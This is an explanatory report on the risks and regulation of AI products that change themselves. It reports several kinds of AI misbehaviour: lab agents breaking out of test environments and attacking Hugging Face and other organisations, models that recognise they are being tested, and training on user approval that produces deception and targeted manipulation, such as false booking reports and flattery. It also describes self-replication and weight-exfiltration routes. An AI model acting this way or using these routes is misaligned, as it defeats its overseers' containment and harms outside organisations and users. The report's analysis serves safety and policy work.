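OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, entirely. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a new product, so it is more credible that the decision was a real sacrifice.

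A company can withhold a model and still build on it. OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as the one it withheld, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report that cites the Wall Street Journal. This may be harmless if the withheld model's faults came from later training, but the new models could inherit any that came from the base.

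GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting software flaws but, in early tests, worse at resisting attempts to get round its rules. OpenAI changed what the model refuses and tightened its default limits. Infobae reports that the company accepts that this makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A newer version can have a weaker safeguard than the one before it, so a builder can't assume that restrictions that were sufficient for one release will be enough for the next.

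### Agents that reached outside systems before release

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved AI that laboratories were still testing or training. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

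METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. That makes the incident seem less like a deliberate rebellion, but it doesn't lessen the harm to Hugging Face.

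Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations, the earliest in April, during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). An experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system's database, according to Rai.

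These cases show that a system can affect the outside world before it is released. They also qualify the "yes" in the table's row for internal use. The laboratories could stop their agents because the models ran on the laboratories' own computers, but they first had to notice what was happening. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, and Anthropic's earliest breach went undisclosed for about three months.

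Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, its customers were using better-protected models than some of its researchers were. Such a gap can be necessary, because testing the worst a model can do often requires turning safeguards off, but that is also when a secure test environment matters most.

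OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. In September it paused training again after further incidents. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access is a much stronger measure than asking a model to stay within bounds, but it prevents training on tasks that need the live internet.

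To check whether Astra would behave the same way, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test involved in the July attack and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. However, six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Astra may also have recognised that some of the tests were tests.

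In these incidents, the agents were acting for laboratories, and the danger came from what they did during a task. Changes to their own weights are not needed to explain it. Because none of the agents was a sold product rewriting itself, the incidents are direct evidence about containment but only indirect evidence about self-optimising products. A product that can rewrite its own tools would still need containment at least as good as those agents needed, because a tool written after release may reach systems that nobody considered during testing.

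### Could a model copy itself?

A model that could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there would turn a hosted release into something like open weights, without the builder's consent. It would have to obtain its weights and computing power, start the copy, and keep it running by paying for the computers and avoiding removal.

The UK AI Security Institute tested these abilities separately in *RepliBench* (2025), using 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. When only the hardest version of each task counted, this fell to 9 groups. The models could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The Institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were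 improving quickly.

Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a real model might get caught after its first failure. A 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts means only about a 7% chance per attempt. A model also has to complete every step in sequence. If it has a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it completes all four only 13% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes all four 66% of the time, so steady progress on individual steps could lead to a sudden rise in danger.

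In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two downloadable models, each with about 70 billion weights, had created working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The weights were already on the machine where the copies ran, so the models did not have to complete the steps that proved hardest in RepliBench. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could keep themselves running on other machines.

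All these tests used models that are now old. Astra's ability to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems probably makes it much better at reaching guarded weights, and the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can get out of a test environment and into another organisation's systems. But to keep running there, a frontier model would need many expensive processors, and a computing company is likely to notice if somebody uses them without paying. Smaller models need far fewer processors, but if their weights are open, anyone can download them, so stealing them would achieve little.

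Builders can also slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting outgoing data. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes at least 100 days, which gives staff time to notice. An agent could more easily copy just its scaffold and notes to another computer and keep using the hosted model through a stolen access key. The builder could stop that copy by cancelling the key, if it knew which one to cancel.

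Goldstein expects that self-improving models might spread themselves across networks around the world, but he offers no test of this. Nobody appears to have documented a model copying its own weights out of a laboratory and keeping itself running, except in experiments. Experiments may become less informative, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested. A builder that relies on being able to withdraw a hosted model should therefore limit what can leave its computers, even if the model never manages to replicate itself in tests.

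## How could it be used for surveillance or manipulation?

A buyer can direct an AI system to watch people or change their minds, even if the builder keeps the power to withdraw the system. A system can also learn to manipulate its users without anyone asking it to, because people often reward flattery. The seller chooses the reward, so it can do a lot about learned manipulation, but it can do much less about a determined buyer, especially a government or a customer running the model on its own computers.

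Ordinary AI products make both surveillance and manipulation possible. Self-optimisation could make a buyer's system more effective, because the system could record which messages changed minds, or which clues identified people, and adjust its methods. It matters even more for learned manipulation, because learning from users' reactions is what causes it. A product that never learns from those reactions may still flatter its users, but it won't get better at it.

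### How approval can teach manipulation

Suppose an assistant trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a man tells it he wants to bet his savings on one company's shares.

1. The model picks its words partly at random, so it gives some users in his position a warning and others encouragement.
2. Users who have already made up their minds tend to rate the encouragement higher.
3. Training makes encouragement more likely in conversations that resemble theirs.
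4. The next version starts from there. Its random variations include stronger encouragement, and the ratings select among those.

Deception can develop in the same way, even if the system has no goal of deceiving anyone. When users can't see what the system did, a false report of success gets a better rating than an honest report of failure.

Because of step 3, a model can learn to treat susceptible users differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of users are susceptible. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 30% of them and 60% of everyone else, while encouragement gets one from 90% of them and 20% of everyone else. A model that is always honest gets 59.4% approval overall, one that encourages everybody gets 21.4%, and one that encourages only the susceptible users gets 60.6%. The company would see the 1.2-point gain over the always-honest model as a routine improvement.

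Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this pattern in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, over several rounds on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Some users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Others asked for a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool was broken. The rest asked about politics or wanted advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking.

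Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained models and the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference at all, probably because they contain few conversations like those that trigger the behaviour.

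The repairs also worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved scores on the safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them.

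All the users in this experiment were simulated. The researchers' descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent, although the results held without these hints. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early view was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

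The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the user trial had gone well. That trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, because a model that wins approval by flattering people will also do well in a trial that measures approval.

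OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Five days is quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The flattery was easy to notice because it was widespread. If the model had flattered only the most susceptible 2% of users, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

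OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to treat it as a reason to block a release, but the incentive to flatter remains. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations that risked disempowering the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Users gave these ratings at the time, so the ratings don't show whether they were still pleased later. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes reports of people whose delusions grew as an assistant kept affirming them. Such reports can't establish how common the problem is.

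Flattery may also make users more dependent on the product. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirms users' views with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges them. If a flattering AI makes human company less satisfying, as the paper's title reports, people may use the AI more. A builder that also rewards frequent use would strengthen this effect.

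A builder can reduce the risk by asking for a second rating weeks later, when users know how the advice turned out, and by giving immediate approval little weight in training. It should also examine the conversations it trains on, because Williams and colleagues found that general tests miss behaviour aimed at a few users, but this may mean reading vulnerable people's most private conversations. Reducing the risk is easier for Composer's builder, which can measure whether code stays in use, than for the builder of a therapy chatbot, which has far fewer objective results to train on.

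### Persuasion on purpose

A campaign, company or government could instead tell a system to change people's minds. The best evidence on how well this works is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, then exchanged messages with either an AI or a human who argued for it. Participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

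| Persuader | Preparation | Extra movement towards the policy, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | As below, plus two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 points |
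| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | The tournament itself | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |

The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

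In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

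This is the best available evidence on how long such effects last in ordinary life, although every conversation took place in a paid study. Outside a study, few people may spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. But many people talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last or add to it. A single conversation seems a weak way to change someone's views permanently, but it may be enough to persuade them to donate immediately.

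The AIs in these experiments followed fixed instructions and didn't learn from their results, as a self-optimising persuader could. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, doesn't allow them to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help train persuasive models. A business running a fundraising chatbot would collect similar data every day. The builder could also serve its own ends by choosing which positions the model argues for.

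### Combining records

The need for people to read what they collect has usually limited surveillance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that AI could remove this limit by analysing widely available information on a huge scale and inferring the most private details of every citizen's life. He points out that US authorities can already buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI makes such data much more revealing, so he wants the law to close this loophole. He also thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, and that both need checks on their power.

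Harmless facts become revealing when someone combines them. In a town of 50,000, about 100 people have a job that one person in 500 does. About eight of those were born in any given month, and if one person in twenty rides a motorbike, probably at most one of the eight does. Someone who mentions their town, job, birth month and motorbike under a false name may therefore be the only match, assuming these facts are unrelated. Once an investigator knows the person's name, purchase and location records can suggest an illness, a religion or an affair that the person never mentioned.

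Two experiments show that AI agents can do this matching. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a well-known case in which researchers had identified people in anonymous film ratings published by Netflix. With the least information, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to a person during harmless tasks, when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

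*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies people from ordinary text. It uses language models to pick out identifying details, searches for people with similar details, and compares the most promising candidates. An agent with internet access identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with high precision, work that would take a human investigator hours.

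Governments are already trying to use AI for surveillance and manipulation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance and influence campaigns. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned every account it had tied to surveillance operations, but that some of those responsible moved to open-source models. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models. Anthropic's cases aren't a fair sample of misuse, because they include only what the company detected, and it chose the most notable and novel ones, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

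A surveillance system that learns from its own results could get worse without its owner noticing. Suppose it searches a million people's accounts for 100 suspects, finds them all, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other people. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people. If the agency rewards the system for the number of people it flags, the system will learn to flag more. The innocent people could point out the errors, but many will never know that the system flagged them.

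### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic, Amodei's company, has fought the most public dispute so far over how a government may use AI. It signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic refused to allow its AI, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. Anthropic rejected that term on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

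The department doesn't want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also fears that Anthropic could change Claude so that it stops performing a task the military depends on. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that Claude is a risk to the supply chain if weapons makers can't use it for their work (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks).

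Anthropic gives a different account of its terms. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court filing in which the company says it had agreed to drop every restriction except the two. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei accepts the military's right to make operational decisions and thinks today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. His essay suggests why a promise to obey the law might not satisfy him on surveillance. If the government can lawfully buy people's data in bulk, "any lawful use" would seem to include having Claude analyse it.

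The courts have split so far because the department used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She added that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (MeriTalk). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted using training to build restrictions into Claude as a way to "manipulate" the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,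 thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

The department's worry about updates is partly justified. A builder that can change a model after selling it can guard against misuse, but the buyer then depends on the builder. The department could choose another supplier, as Judge Lin said, and that would solve the problem for its own systems. But Claude could still be in contractors' systems, which the appeals court also considered a risk.

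Neither outcome would do much to protect the people who might be watched. Even if Anthropic wins, another supplier can accept the terms it refused. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, welcomes Lin's ruling but objects that Congress has left Americans' privacy "reliant on the whims of private companies".

### What the seller can prevent

A seller has four main safeguards against a buyer who wants to watch or manipulate people. All of them work best when the seller hosts the model.

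| Safeguard | Hosted by the seller | Private installation | State buyer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The seller can close the account | The seller may never learn of a breach | The state may demand wider terms or punish a refusal | The builder can rarely enforce them |
| Customer vetting | Keeps out known abusers, but may miss front companies | Works only before the sale | The buyer's aims may change with its government | Impossible, since anyone can download the model |
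| Logs | Can reveal a pattern across many requests | The customer controls them | The state may keep them secret | The builder receives none |
| Refusal by the model | The seller can add classifiers and fix gaps | The customer may find ways round it unobserved | The state may demand a version that refuses less | Further training can remove it |

Even on a hosted service, surveillance can be hard to recognise. A bank checking for fraud and a secret police force may both ask a model to match names, addresses and payments. A careful buyer can also split the work into requests that each look innocent. Logs help the seller see the whole pattern, but they create another store of private data that somebody could steal or demand.

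Self-optimisation weakens these safeguards further. Shao and colleagues found that even notes on harmless work can weaken an agent's refusals, so an agent that has spent months learning from an agency's investigations could refuse less than the version the seller tested. If it runs on the agency's own computers, the seller won't know whether its refusals have weakened.

Limiting how many people a customer can search for would be more robust than judging each request. If the software allows searches on only 50 people a day, checking a city of a million would take nearly 55 years, while a detective with a few suspects would hardly notice the limit. The seller would have to enforce it across all of a customer's accounts and keep it where the system can't edit it. The limit wouldn't protect a journalist or dissident whom the buyer had singled out. A state could also avoid it by using an open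 model instead.

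## Can laws and ethics bodies keep up with a product that changes itself?

Lawmakers can keep up with most products that learn after sale if they approve limits on change in advance instead of reviewing every version. European product law and US medical-device law already work roughly this way. Laboratories that use AI to build more capable AI are harder to regulate, because nobody can describe the new system's abilities beforehand. The most serious proposals would slow this process until people can check each step, but none had become law by early December 2026.

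### Why rules arrive late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes much the same choice for AI. Premature rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while waiting may mean accepting a high level of risk. He thinks research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks, so he wants companies to adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. However, companies can also weaken their commitments when they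 revise them.

The pacing problem is the related worry that technology changes faster than law. In June 2026, Amodei compared AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature who needs a day to say hello.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force 1,198 days later, on 1 August 2024. In that time, a product that changes daily would go through about 1,200 versions, and one on Cursor's five-hour cycle about 5,750. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026 or later. A further law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, about 2,400 days after the proposal, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

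Counting versions exaggerates the problem, though. A ban on selling medical records covers the 1,200th version of a product as well as the first. A rule goes out of date when a product does something the drafters didn't foresee, as happened to the AI Act before it was finished. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

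### What the AI Act requires after sale

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Before selling one, the builder must show that it meets requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. For many uses, the builder carries out this assessment itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the builder didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

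Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning: a change doesn't count as substantial if the builder determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The builder of a hiring tool could write, for example, that the tool will adjust how it scores work experience each month, as long as its error rates for men and women stay within two points of each other. The builder could then make those adjustments without a new assessment. If the tool started to read applicants' social media, the exception would no longer apply.

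This is a legal version of the bounded design described earlier, and its effect depends on how widely the builder draws the bounds, which the Act does not limit. A plan that amounted to "the system will improve itself from use" would exempt almost everything. Where builders assess their own systems, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan before sale.

Article 15 also requires builders of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool that retrains on the careers of people it selected runs this risk, because it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done. A coding assistant such as Composer would not normally count as high-risk, so this duty wouldn't have applied when its reward led it to ask too many questions.

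The Act's ban on manipulation has applied to every AI system, high-risk or not, since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The techniques must have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and according to a recital, the ban applies even if nobody intended the harm. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

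That wording helps with manipulation that a system learns from users' approval, but a builder could still argue that a technique nobody chose isn't "purposefully" manipulative. A separate ban covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't clearly cover people who are gullible or emotionally dependent, as the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were.

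General-purpose models have their own rules, and the difficulty is deciding when somebody has made a new model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Qwen3.5 edited its own weights in a few hours on one graphics processor. Those edits would have fallen far below that threshold even if they had removed all the model's refusals.

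### Who pays when a product learns something harmful

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that come on to the market after 9 December 2026. It works without anyone approving each version of a product. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but needn't prove that the maker was careless.

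A court judging whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Suppose a heating controller learns to save fuel by letting bedrooms get so cold that an elderly man falls ill. Under the old rules, its maker could have argued that the fault didn't exist when the controller left the factory, but that defence now fails if the fault came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control.

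Control includes the ability to supply updates, so running the product on a customer's computer doesn't by itself free the maker from liability. If a customer substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, the customer takes on the maker's liability. When an agent rewrites its own tools in response to a customer's work, it is less clear who made the modification. A maker that advertised this ability would have trouble arguing that the change was outside its control. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

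The directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It would not cover the man whose assistant encouraged him to bet his savings on one company's shares, because he lost only money. Claimants also need evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose it, and must presume a defect if the company refuses, but a product that changes every day may no longer exist in the form that caused the harm. A careful builder will therefore keep every version and a record of who used each one and when.

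Liability gives builders a reason to run checks that regulators haven't thought of yet. But it applies only after someone has been harmed, and a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, so liability is a poor safeguard against catastrophe.

### One medical product, two approvals

Medicine has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA expects the changes to be specific and verifiable, and the device must keep its intended use.

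Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of adults' retinas, refers people with signs of diabetic eye disease to a specialist, and retrains every month. The company's plan allows retraining on new photographs from two named cameras. A new version may go into use only if it detects at least 90% of known cases in a locked set of test images and wrongly refers at most 10% of healthy people.

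In the EU, a notified body (an organisation that governments authorise to assess products) would examine the same software under medical-device law. That assessment would also cover the AI Act's requirements once they apply.

| Change | Fresh approval from the FDA? | New assessment under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that passes the plan's tests | No | No, if the first assessment covered it |
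| Adding the second named camera, with tests passed | No | No, if the first assessment covered it |
| Retraining that finds only 88% of cases | Yes, if the company still wants to use that version | Yes, if the company releases it and it no longer meets the requirements |
| Retraining by a method that the plan doesn't describe | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, if it affects compliance |
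| Use on children | Yes | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
| Detecting glaucoma as well | Yes | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
| Letting the software rewrite its own release tests | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

A "no" in the last column doesn't remove every duty, because European medical-device law has its own rules on reporting significant changes to the notified body. A maker could therefore write one plan for both markets and still have more paperwork in Europe.

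A plan can also miss failures that its tests don't measure. Suppose 10% of patients have cataracts, which make the photographs cloudy. If the software's detection rate fell from 92% to 72% among these patients and stayed at 92% for everyone else, the overall rate would fall only to 90%, and the new version would pass. The company should set a minimum for patients with cataracts too, but somebody has to think of that before approval.

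The retina software is an easy case because it does one job and doctors can tell whether it was right. A general office assistant has no short list of intended uses, but advance approval suits it moderately well if regulators limit what it may do. Advance approval hardly suits the training of a successor at all, because the laboratory wants abilities that it can't list.

### The first frontier laws

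US states have begun by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most computing-intensive models to publish a safety framework and report on each new or substantially modified model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, where a self-improvement loop would run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

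Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which adds outside audits. But according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors assess only whether a company follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another that it really uses. Anthropic supported the state laws, but Amodei conceded in his June policy framework that transparency was no longer enough.

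On 18 November 2026 California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that proposes much stronger powers for the state. It recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown if catastrophe is imminent, and placing independent monitors inside laboratories. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think a state may be the best hope for fast action, and report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

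Changes to the FRONTIER Act show how quickly opinion in Congress has moved. The first version, from July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that the bill would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The revised version, which Representative Lori Trahan outlined on 19 November, makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

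Two rival bills followed within weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power to stop a model | Rule on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models | Treats it as a category of catastrophic risk, but sets no binding safety standards |
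| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the resources that go into them, and require human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

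None of the bills will be easy to pass. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act faster than Congress.

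Governments can move much faster when they act without new legislation. In June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and officials approved access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, calls this a de facto licensing regime. He welcomes the government acting at all, but notes that it had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Officials needed very little time to stop the release, so the pacing problem here was in writing the rules.

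### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026) published the most detailed plan from an AI developer on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay builds on his September argument that safety work needed time to catch up with capabilities, and proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out all five principles.

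1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security every time they start training or internally using a new frontier model, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
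3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not help to develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching gains in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but he suggests no figures for the thresholds.

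The essay distinguishes AI that assists researchers from full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei calls dangerous and ill-advised for any company. He thinks today's models can't do the latter but may be able to soon. He still rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might overtake democracies, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He also wants the US to tighten controls on chips for China.

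Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, and neither thinks liability is enough by itself.

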